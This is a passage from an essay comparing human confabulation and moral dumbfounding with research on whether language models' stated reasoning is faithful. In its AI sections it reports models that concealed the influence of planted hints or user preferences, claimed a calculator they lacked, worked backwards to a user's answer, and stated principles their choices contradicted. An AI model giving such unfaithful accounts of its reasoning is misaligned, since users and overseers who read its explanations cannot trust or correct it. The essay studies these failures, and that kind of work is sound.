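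The experiment also challenges people who trust intuition over explanations. Hall and colleagues point out that if their participants had real moral gut feelings about these statements, the reversed ones ought to have felt wrong. Joan, the school secretary, might not be able to say why she reports gifts from strangers, but she would surely notice if a form showed her recommending that they be ignored. The people in the park lacked both a reliable explanation and a reliable reaction, but they were not chosen for their wisdom, and most had probably never had to act on their opinions about these questions. Among politically active participants, those who rated current issues noticed more of the reversals at the time than those who rated abstract principles, which suggests that experience with a question helps people notice when their answer has been changed.

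Patient questioning also seems to help, as it did with the surgeons and nurses. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the swapping experiment but had a trained interviewer help participants describe how they had made some of their choices. With this help, participants noticed about 80 per cent of the swaps. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves allowed that people might report more accurately if someone coached them or interrupted them at the right moment. What people say in ordinary conversation, where most people explain themselves, is therefore a poor guide to what they could discover about their reasons.

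### Julie and Mark

In moral dumbfounding, people keep their verdict after running out of reasons for it. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) described interviews with about thirty University of Virginia students in *Moral dumbfounding*, a departmental report from Lund University. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, each student judged three stories. One was Kohlberg's problem about Heinz and the drug, where the researchers expected ordinary reasoning, and the others were about cannibalism and incest. Each student was also asked to drink juice into which the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away their soul.

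In the incest story, which became famous, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark decide to have sex once while on holiday from college. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, only 20 per cent of the students thought that the siblings had done nothing wrong. When the others mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that neither had happened in the story. By the end, the figure had risen to 32 per cent. Many of the rest said that they couldn't explain their view but still knew that the siblings had done wrong.

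Jonathan Haidt thinks people feel a flash of revulsion, judge the act wrong, and only then look for reasons. If he is right, the student who said "because of inbreeding" was not reporting what moved her, since she gave up that reason but kept her verdict. A later experiment by Haidt and Björklund supports his interpretation. According to a university course page, *Moral Dumbfounding*, people who had to keep something else in mind during the interview were more often dumbfounded but reached the same verdicts, so finding reasons apparently took effort that reaching the verdicts did not.

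### Did the students really have no reasons?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that students didn't believe the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nothing bad would come of it (20).

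In a second study, the researchers interviewed 28 students much as Haidt's team had. Twenty-one thought the siblings had done wrong, and nobody who heard the counterarguments changed their mind. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so by the usual standard they were dumbfounded. Yet none of the 21 believed the siblings' act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, students admitted they had been wrong to drop their reasons, and most said they had felt under pressure or thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

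Some students had dropped reasons that the counterarguments didn't address. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred, but many had objected that the siblings *could* have been harmed. Royzman and colleagues compare this objection to condemning a drunk driver who gets home safely.

In their third study, the researchers looked among 53 students for anyone who met the full definition of dumbfounding. Such a student would have to believe that the siblings had done no harm, believe that breaking a moral rule is acceptable if it harms nobody, and still condemn them. Fourteen students held both beliefs, and four of them had said that the siblings' behaviour was not OK. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one explained he had meant only that society disapproves, which left one student out of 53 who met the definition.

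In *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Stupefaction* (2012), Daniel Jacobson argues that people's failure to produce their reasons doesn't show that they have none. A clever interviewer can leave a student speechless even when there are reasons to give. Royzman and colleagues credit Jacobson with the point that almost every tradition in Western ethics has grounds for condemning Julie and Mark.

But the existence of a good reason does not show that it was the student's reason. As Cullity's poisoner illustrates, she must also be sensitive to it and take it as a reason. Some evidence suggests that students were sensitive to harm. In the third study, those who believed that the siblings' relationship would survive intact were much more likely to approve, and once the researchers took this belief into account, disgust no longer predicted the verdict. The evidence is not conclusive, because people may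 expect an act to end badly because they already think it is wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but reply that people sincerely hold beliefs formed in this way, and so still have a reason to disapprove. That may answer the claim that the students had no reasons, but it doesn't show that they had those reasons before they disapproved.

Cillian McHugh and his colleagues have tried to measure how common dumbfounding is. They replicated the original interviews, then developed a version for larger samples in which people read counterarguments on a screen and can choose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) reports that 20 and 16 per cent of people in two such samples were dumbfounded, or 32 and 24 per cent if one also counts those whose only reason was a bare assertion such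 as "it's just wrong". *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the research to samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa.

McHugh and colleagues also answer Royzman's near-zero estimate. They summarise a 2020 study in which they found that his team's criteria for ruling people out had a false exclusion rate of 50 per cent. Their own criteria had a rate of under 10 per cent and still left some people dumbfounded. The criticism is fair, since someone who agrees with a reason when she sees it on a list may never have thought of it before. Their explanation for dumbfounding is that people learn to classify some acts as wrong without ever discussing why, as with taboos, which people seldom talk about. A teacher who had learned from years of colleagues' frowns that certain remarks are unkind might also be unable to say why.

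Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much rarer than the original interviews suggested, and most people who condemn Julie and Mark probably have some reason. Royzman's interviews also show that "I have no reason" can be as unreliable as any other report about one's own mind. Fifteen students said something close to this even though they believed the siblings had harmed each other. When an expert says she can't explain a judgment, she may likewise mean that she can't give an explanation she thinks the questioner will accept.

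### How an invented reason can be useful

Even if people make up their reasons afterwards, the habit may be worth having. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues for this in *Rationalization is Rational* (2020). In his account, a person rationalises when she acts, works out the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and then adopts them. He calls the result a useful fiction, because reasoning did not produce the action, but whatever did may contain information that reasoning could use.

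He starts from the idea that people act on habit, instinct and social norms as well as reasoning. Habits reflect what has worked before, and norms may reflect what worked for other people. But neither comes with a statement of what it is good for, so nobody can reason from it directly. Rationalising turns some of that information into beliefs and desires that can guide new decisions.

Suppose the teacher who held back her criticism did so from a trained reaction, without thinking about the boy's confidence. At lunch she works out that he would have taken criticism as proof that he couldn't write. She didn't think this at the time, but it may be what her reaction, shaped by years of watching pupils, was responding to. When the school moves its marking online and she can no longer see her pupils' faces, she can still act on this belief.

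For this to work, people have to adopt the reasons they make up, and there is evidence that they do. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in choice blindness experiments come to prefer an option they had rejected within seconds of being led to think they had chosen it. The change can also last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of the participants' answers about their political opinions, then asked for their opinions again a week later. The participants' opinions had moved towards the false answers, and considerably further if they had also given arguments for them.

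These experiments support Cushman's account of what people do, but they also show that rationalising is only as useful as whatever produced the action. The participants adopted opinions that an experimenter had planted, so their arguments had no hidden information to extract. The doctor on the ward where nobody tells patients that they are dying will conclude from his habit that bad news harms them, and will then avoid the subject on principle as well as out of habit.

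### Whether the explanation fits her choices

Annas holds that an expert's early thoughts disappear from view but come back when she needs to explain herself. On this view, an explanation is a kind of memory, and the experiments give us reason to doubt that people can usually tell such memories from inventions. A defender of the articulacy requirement can give up Annas's claim and keep most of what matters. The teacher's explanation at lunch need not describe what went on in her mind that morning, as long as it fits her choices and predicts what she will do next.

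Suppose a sceptical colleague thinks she just dislikes scenes. Her explanation and his both fit what she did that morning, but they predict different behaviour in other situations.

| Situation | She waits when criticism would seem like proof of failure | She waits when criticism might cause a scene |
|---|---|---|
| A discouraged pupil who never makes a fuss | She waits | She goes ahead |
| A confident pupil who shouts when criticised | She goes ahead | She waits |
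| A discouraged pupil she is writing to by e-mail | She waits | She goes ahead |

If she regularly does what the middle column describes, her explanation is accurate about how she judges, even if she thought of it afterwards. The test doesn't depend on her sincerity or memory. Joan's "I pass on the serious ones" fails it because she kept quiet about the divorce. Researchers can apply similar tests to language models.

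Only cases she was not thinking of when she made up the explanation count, since it is easy to find a description that fits what one has already done. They should also include earlier choices, because adopting an explanation may make her later choices fit it. A woman in the park who talked herself into supporting surveillance might vote for it the following year. Her argument would correctly predict that vote but would still be wrong about why she had filled in the survey as she did. A correct prediction may be enough for a parent who wants to know how the teacher will treat his son, but not for one who wants to know whether she treated him fairly last week.

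An explanation can also match a person's behavior in most situations and fail in one that matters. Someone may say that she helps people in trouble, and do so whenever she is alone, but fail to help when others are present. A single conversation would not reveal this. It would be necessary to observe many of her choices, which a parent or a patient can seldom do.

A person can pass the test even if someone else gives the explanation. The colleague at the back of the classroom could also fill in the table, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect him to be about as accurate as the teacher. Cushman's account suggests why it is still better for the teacher to have the explanation. She is the one who has to decide what to do about the next pupil, and she can use the explanation only if she knows it.

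An accurate explanation can also reflect badly on the person who gives it. The doctor says that he avoids talking about death to protect his patients' hopes. If that were his reason, we would expect him to answer a mother who needs to plan for her children and asks him directly, but he doesn't. "I avoid conversations that upset me" fits everything he does. If he could say that, he would be more articulate about himself than most people, but he would still be judging badly. He would at least know what he had to change.

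## Whether AI systems' stated reasons match what drives their answers

The teacher's colleague can test her explanation only by waiting to see how she treats other pupils, but researchers can test a language model's explanation in an afternoon by asking the same question again with one detail changed and no record of the earlier answer. They can also trace some of the computation inside the model. Early experiments mostly found explanations that omitted something that had affected the answer. Later ones found that explanations also contain a fair amount of accurate information about how models choose.

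### How a language model comes to give reasons

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token by running a long numerical calculation on all the text so far, including what it has already written.

Suppose someone asks a model whether the teacher should hold back her criticism, gets the answer "wait", and then asks why. The model generates its explanation from the conversation so far, which now includes "wait". The explanation can't have produced the answer, because it came later. Like the teacher's explanation at lunch, it may still be accurate. But a model trained on millions of human explanations can also write a good one by finding reasons to wait, whether or not those reasons influenced its answer.

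A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Companies now train "reasoning models" to write long ones, usually separate from the answer shown to the user. A chain of thought can affect the answer because the model calculates later tokens from earlier ones. But it also uses the original question at every step, so something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

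Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning matches what produced its answer. Suppose the model advised waiting because the person asking clearly wanted that answer, but its explanation mentioned only the boy's confidence. The explanation would be unfaithful, even though the boy's confidence might be an excellent reason to wait.

### Planted hints

In the basic test of faithfulness, researchers change part of the input and check whether the model's stated reasons mention the change. For example, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is (B). If the model switches to (B), the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions it. The experiment in which word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" led students to name Tide worked in much the same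 way.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether models' stated reasons match what drives their answers. Text suggesting a particular answer shifted the models' answers significantly, but their chains of thought didn't mention it, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in models trained to reason at length, including the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The researchers found that reasoning models rarely mention using hints that influenced them, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). Some models have written "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint.

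Results from more recent models are better, at least for readers who can see the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. In 10,506 cases, a misleading hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not. Neither acknowledged it in 11.8 per cent, and only the answer did in 0.5 per cent, which leaves about 32 per cent in which both did. The chain of thought therefore acknowledged the hint in nearly nine cases out of ten, compared with about one in three for the final answer.

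A model can acknowledge a hint, though, without admitting that it acted on it. Its chain of thought might note that the user is a conservative and then argue for the conservative side as if on the merits. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted how often models that took the user's preferred side wrote that they were tailoring their answer to the user. The study tested 15 open-weight models from eight families, including GPT-OSS, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. One scenario was a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models got a clue about the user's political or ethical preferences, such as whether the user judged actions by their consequences or by duties.

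All 15 models more often admitted to tailoring their answers when the clue stated the user's preference outright than when they had to infer it from something like an email chain. They also admitted it more often when the clue was in the user's message than when it came from a software tool. This second difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, so findings about one model may not apply to another. Across all the cases with a clue, every model was more likely to take the user's side without admitting that it was tailoring its answer when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that gap by at most 7 percentage points.

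Gema and colleagues could not be certain that the clue had produced any particular answer. They counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm side without a clue, but each question had two sides, so some answers would presumably have matched the user's preference by chance, just as some students would have said "Tide" anyway. Another language model judged what the model had admitted in each transcript. The main findings held when a second model did the judging, though the absolute figures differed.

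Developers care about such results because they read chains of thought to check what their models are doing, especially when a model acts on its own and its actions are hard to check directly.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Suppose the user suggests (B), which leads the model to check (B) first, and the model finds a sound argument for it. A chain of thought that gives only this argument is incomplete, but it may well describe what settled the answer. Sandis used a similar argument to defend the shopper who bought the softest stockings. The defence is weaker if the same model argues for (C) when the user suggests (C) instead, because the model then seems to fit its arguments to the answer.

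Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions that reached an answer by a plainly illogical step without admitting it. To test whether the models could recognize such steps, the researchers had each model check its own solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an illogical step in all 13 solutions in which a person had confirmed one. The researchers took results like this to suggest that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also reported illogical steps in 40 of the other 56 solutions, so it may just have been too quick to call a step illogical.

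### Adding 36 and 59

In experiments with hints, researchers infer what happened inside a model from changes in its answers. Researchers at Anthropic have also tried to trace the computation directly, by identifying patterns of activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku that stand for things such as "a number ending in 9" and working out how those patterns affect one another.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two calculations that ran side by side. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, because the model had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

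The model's explanation, that it carried the 1, describes the method schools teach, and that method does give 95. The explanation justifies the answer but misreports how the model reached it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, written by people who carried the 1, and learned to add by a different route. Training also shaped whatever calculation got sums right, whether or not it resembled those explanations.

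Joan, the school secretary, also misdescribes her method when she says that she passes on the serious ones. Following her account would lead to mistakes, though, while following the model's would produce correct sums. Checking whether an explanation would work as a method therefore doesn't show whether it describes the method used.

The example is weaker evidence against chains of thought than against explanations given afterwards. The model had to answer in one word, so it could not carry the 1 in writing. If it had written out the schoolbook steps first, they might have produced the answer, and its description would have been at least partly true.

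However, the same researchers also found false chains of thought. They asked the model to work with the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and they found no sign of any real calculation. In another version, the user gave a result he said he had worked out by hand. The model worked backwards from that result to find an intermediate figure that would lead to it, then presented this as a step in its own working. When the researchers changed the user's result, the chain of thought led to the new one. But when the problem needed only the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the root of 64, and it reached the right answer whatever the user had suggested.

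The same model can write both faithful and unfaithful chains of thought, and a reader can't easily tell them apart by tone. The researchers can't say how common each kind is, because they chose examples their tools could handle, and those tools show only part of the computation.

### Explanations that predict what a model will do

Most of these tests are designed to find failures. They can show that an explanation left something out but not how much it got right, and they cannot measure anything when a model ignores the planted hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how much explanations help someone predict what a model will do next. This is close to the test for the teacher's explanation of why she waited.

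Their procedure had four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same data, differing in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the new case. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
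4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers check both predictions.

They report the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible: (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it). For example, if explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the improvement is 10 of a possible 30 points, or a third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate, by 11 to 36.5 per cent of the maximum possible improvement, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Larger models gave more helpful explanations in some families, but the researchers found no clear trend among the proprietary models.

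Mayne and colleagues had other models explain the same answers, to test whether any sensible explanation would help simply by reminding the predictor that age matters in heart disease. Nisbett and Wilson had raised a similar doubt about people, whose explanations seemed no better than an outsider's guess. A model's own explanations helped the predictors more than those of other models, even stronger ones. This is good evidence that the explanations carried information about the model that an outsider didn't have. It doesn't show that the model observed its own reasoning, since whatever makes a model give weight to age may also make it write about age.

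In about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men, which contradicted the principle it had given.

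Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal might be due to chance, since models pick tokens partly at random. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair of questions. If the pattern is real, both models gave a principle that many philosophers would respect, but their answers depended on the sex of the victims.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant facts, as the Dreyfus brothers would say human experts do too. The wider results mostly support this explanation over the idea that models hide prejudices their training discourages them from admitting. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most likely to mislead when the two cases differed in education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more likely than usual. Education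 and occupation are obviously relevant to income, so the models had little reason to hide using them.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

In most experiments, researchers don't know in advance what drove the model's answers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 characters, each facing a different kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, which set how much the character cared about features such as a flat's floor space or ceiling height. A negative weight meant the character disliked the feature, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

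The researchers then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 of each character's choices, without ever showing them the weights. Afterwards the models chose between new options, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The models couldn't work this out from their choices, which were not in the conversation, or guess it from common sense, because the preferences were random.

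The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The same models without the training on choices scored 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not just guessing what people usually want. When the researchers also trained the models on examples of accurate reports about half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Training on accurate reports also helped with preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71.

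People given similar tasks have reached correlations of about 0.80 at best, according to Plunkett and colleagues, and in some studies have done much worse. A correlation of 0.54 leaves most of the variation in the real weights unexplained. A buyer who relied on such a report would often be wrong about which feature mattered most.

This experiment doesn't contradict the ones with hints, because Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models *can* report what influences them when asked directly, while the experiments with hints test whether models mention it unprompted. Cullity's distinction between having the competence to describe one's reasons and using it applies here. A model might be able to report that it gives weight to a user's opinion but never mention this in its chain of thought. Floor space is also an easier subject than most moral reasons. The researchers supplied the list of features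 and the models only had to put a number on each, whereas the teacher's difficulty was in finding the feature.

### What models can report about themselves

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected, that is, got their answers by accessing their own workings. Training a model to choose as if it disliked high ceilings may separately have taught it to describe itself as disliking them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on introspection mixed.

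Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. But a model could do this by working out what it would answer and describing the result, without any information about why it would answer that way. The survey also cites contrary evidence from Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

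Another method is to insert a pattern that stands for a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in some trials the models named the concept. One model that received the pattern for text in capital letters reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The paper also warns that apparent introspection is often an illusion, and that models encounter nothing like these insertions in training or ordinary use.

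*Latent Introspection* (2026) found a much weaker effect in a mid-sized open-weight model. With a simple question, adding a concept raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, so the model still almost always answered "no". Better prompts made the effect much stronger. Surgeons and nurses could also say more about their work when an interviewer asked the right questions. In both cases, a first answer of "no" or "I don't know" is weak evidence that there is nothing to report.

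Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to identify which parts of a model's activity the model can report. Working at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they looked for patterns that, on average across many texts, make the model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at any moment, and together they form what the researchers call the J-space.

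In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was active. When they replaced this with the pattern for "rugby", the model named rugby as the sport it had thought of. They also divided the model's internal representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically only 6 to 7 per cent of it, and the rest. Replacing the J-space part with the corresponding part of another concept brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the rest.

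These results are evidence that models don't invent everything they report about themselves. The report in this experiment depended on what was active inside the model, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the same patterns are involved in multi-step reasoning. But a model can use information that it isn't in a position to report. The researchers gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked only for the next word, it produced an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared among the active patterns. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" did appear, and the model named it correctly. The model was sensitive to the grammar in both cases, but the label became available only when the question required it.

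Someone who holds McDowell's view of kindness could say the same of the man at the party, who responds to the guest's loneliness without thinking of his act as kind. But it would be rash to draw conclusions about people from this. The method picks out patterns linked to single tokens, so it misses many concepts that take several words to express. The researchers say it captures the structure only approximately. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of its researchers.

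In the experiment that bears most directly on practical wisdom, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained it to behave differently in those situations. Patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active there, and when the researchers removed those patterns, most of the improvement disappeared.

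Annas would expect something like this, since she thinks that learning to give reasons helps people act well. It also fits Cushman's suggestion that reasons people make up can go on to guide what they do. But the training improved behaviour because the model used much the same internal patterns for talking and acting, which may be less true of people. The result also shows only that learning to state principles can improve conduct, and a model might behave just as well after some other training that left it unable to state any.

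### High-minded answers to moral dilemmas

Few of these experiments concern moral judgment. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six moral dilemmas to 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The dilemmas included the Heinz dilemma, the trolley problem and whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. The researchers collected more than 600 answers and had other language models score them by Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning.

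| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: punishment and self-interest | 1% | about 15% |
| 3: other people's expectations | 3% | about 15% |
| 4: rules and social order | 10% | about 50% |
| 5–6: abstract principles | 86% | about 20% |

The models scored about equally high on every dilemma, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers asked them to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training which rewards answers people find ethical has taught the models to talk like mature moral reasoners without reasoning like them, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

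Most models gave justifications that broadly fitted the action they chose, but some gave principled justifications for choices that the researchers considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

The study shows convincingly that models write in the language of principles, but its scoring can't establish much about the reasoning that produces that language. As Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what companies train models to write, so high scores may reflect only that resemblance. They respond that a model trained mainly for programming used a sparser moral vocabulary and scored lower. This supports their claim that training shapes the language, but leaves open whether the models that use it reason well. No people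 checked the scores, and the judges were language models with similar training, which might favor the same phrases. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how far individual models differ from people.

It is also unclear why the human pattern should be the standard. If half of adults reason mainly from rules, a model that reasons from principles may just be reasoning differently, or better. Kasat and colleagues treat similar scores on different dilemmas as a sign that the models aren't responding to the problems. But two answers can both appeal to principles and have nothing else in common, and a good moral philosopher would probably get similar scores on all six dilemmas. Gilligan's objection also applies, because a model that answered as Amy did might score lower than one that recited a right to life.

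The gap between justification and action is the finding closest to faithfulness, but Kohlberg's stages are a poor way to measure it. The stages describe reasons, and people can have very different reasons for the same act. A man may refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison, because the law forbids it, or because he thinks a society where people take what they need would protect nobody's rights. The refusal itself doesn't belong to any stage. So when a model gives a principled justification for a choice that usually goes with rule-following, it may be incoherent, or it may have an unusual but good argument.

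A justification can also fit an action and still be unfaithful. Kasat and colleagues compared justification and action within a single answer. GPT-5.2's first answer about the car would have passed that comparison easily, because a principle against taking active measures fits going straight on. Only the second question, which swapped the men and women, gave reason to doubt the justification.

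## Whether to demand justifications from AI systems

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to advise on requests for patients' records. A university team asks for the records of 4,000 people with diabetes, and the model advises the hospital to refuse because the patients never consented to research. The hospital's data officer makes the final decision, so she must decide how much weight to give that explanation. She could require a reason with every piece of advice and trust the advice more when the reason is good, or she could judge the model by its verdicts alone.

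### Why the officer might insist on reasons

If the model read X-rays, the officer could check its readings against biopsies, but she has no such check on its moral verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate models' moral abilities. It argues that evaluators should look more at how well a model reasons than at whether it reaches the accepted verdict, because people dispute which moral verdicts are correct.

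A reason also gives the officer something to check, whereas a bare "refuse" doesn't show her where the model might have gone wrong. If the reason is that the patients never consented, she can look at the admission forms. She may find that most of the patients ticked a box in 2019 allowing research, in which case she has caught a mistake without having to settle any question in ethics.

A model that has given correct verdicts may also fail on new cases. Suppose the model agreed with the hospital's ethics committee on 95 of 100 past requests. If nearly all the requests the committee refused came from companies, a model that just refused companies would have done about as well. But that model would approve a request from a charity that planned to pass the records to insurers. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and co-authors,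 some of them at Google DeepMind, call the ability to produce appropriate answers moral performance. Moral competence is the ability to produce them because of the morally relevant considerations. They argue that people need to know about a model's competence to predict what it will do next. In a passage quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they write that proof of competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

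Finally, people may have a claim to reasons however good the model's judgment is, as the neighbour with the blocked driveway did. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for this on practical grounds. When an algorithm turns someone down for credit or a job and nobody tells her why, she can't tell whether the decision was mistaken or discriminatory, so she can't challenge it.

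### Why she might ignore them

If the officer asks the same model to defend releasing the records, it will probably do that well too. It can argue that the team will remove the patients' names, that writing to 4,000 people would delay the research by a year, and that people with diabetes have the most to gain from it. A barrister can also argue either side, which is why nobody treats her closing speech as evidence of what she believes. A model trained on an enormous amount of human argument has been exposed to a good case for almost every verdict anyone has defended, so the officer learns little from its good case for this one.

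People do find such cases convincing. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice by Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that current ones almost always give a more sophisticated and sensible answer to a moral problem than most people would.

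Dillion and colleagues' title rightly refers to *perceived* expertise, because ratings show how advice strikes readers. Style may partly explain those ratings. In a similar study by Aharoni and colleagues, people compared a model's moral explanations with those of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the model's advantage to its writing style. Style is a less obvious explanation for Appiah's lower ratings, since he writes far better than most students, but a newspaper columnist also writes to interest people and may not try to sound as thorough as possible.

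Opponents of demanding reasons also worry about its effect on training. Developers can reward a justification only if some person or program scores it, so they reward text that the scorer approves of. The easiest way to win approval may be to judge well and report the judgment accurately, or it may be to mention whatever considerations the scorer likes. If customers such as the hospital insist on good justifications, companies have more reason to train models to write them, and a good justification becomes weaker evidence of good judgment. The officer may then be worse off than if she had received no reasons. If she saw only the word "refuse", she would probably think the request through herself, but a well-written paragraph about autonomy might persuade her that she doesn't need to.

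These arguments count strongly against treating an impressive justification as proof of good judgment, but much less against the officer's other uses for reasons. She can check whether the patients consented even if consent appears in the model's justification only because it sounds good.

### Learning to judge and learning to explain

A good explanation is evidence of good judgment only if people who judge well give such explanations more often than people who judge badly. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of people with good judgment about privacy could explain the refusal as well as the model did, and 30 per cent of people with poor judgment could. If the officer initially thought a new colleague was equally likely to have good or poor judgment, hearing such an explanation should make her 75 per cent confident that his judgment is good (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). Suppose also that 98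 per cent of models with good judgment could write the explanation, and 95 per cent of models with poor judgment could. If she started with the same even odds for a model, reading its explanation should make her only about 51 per cent confident that its judgment is good.

The human figures are plausible because people usually learn to judge and to explain from the same teachers on the same occasions. A father who finds his son reading a sister's diary tells him to put it back because it's private. The boy learns to leave diaries alone, and he learns what to say when a friend picks one up. By the time he can talk sensibly about privacy, he has probably been practicing it for years.

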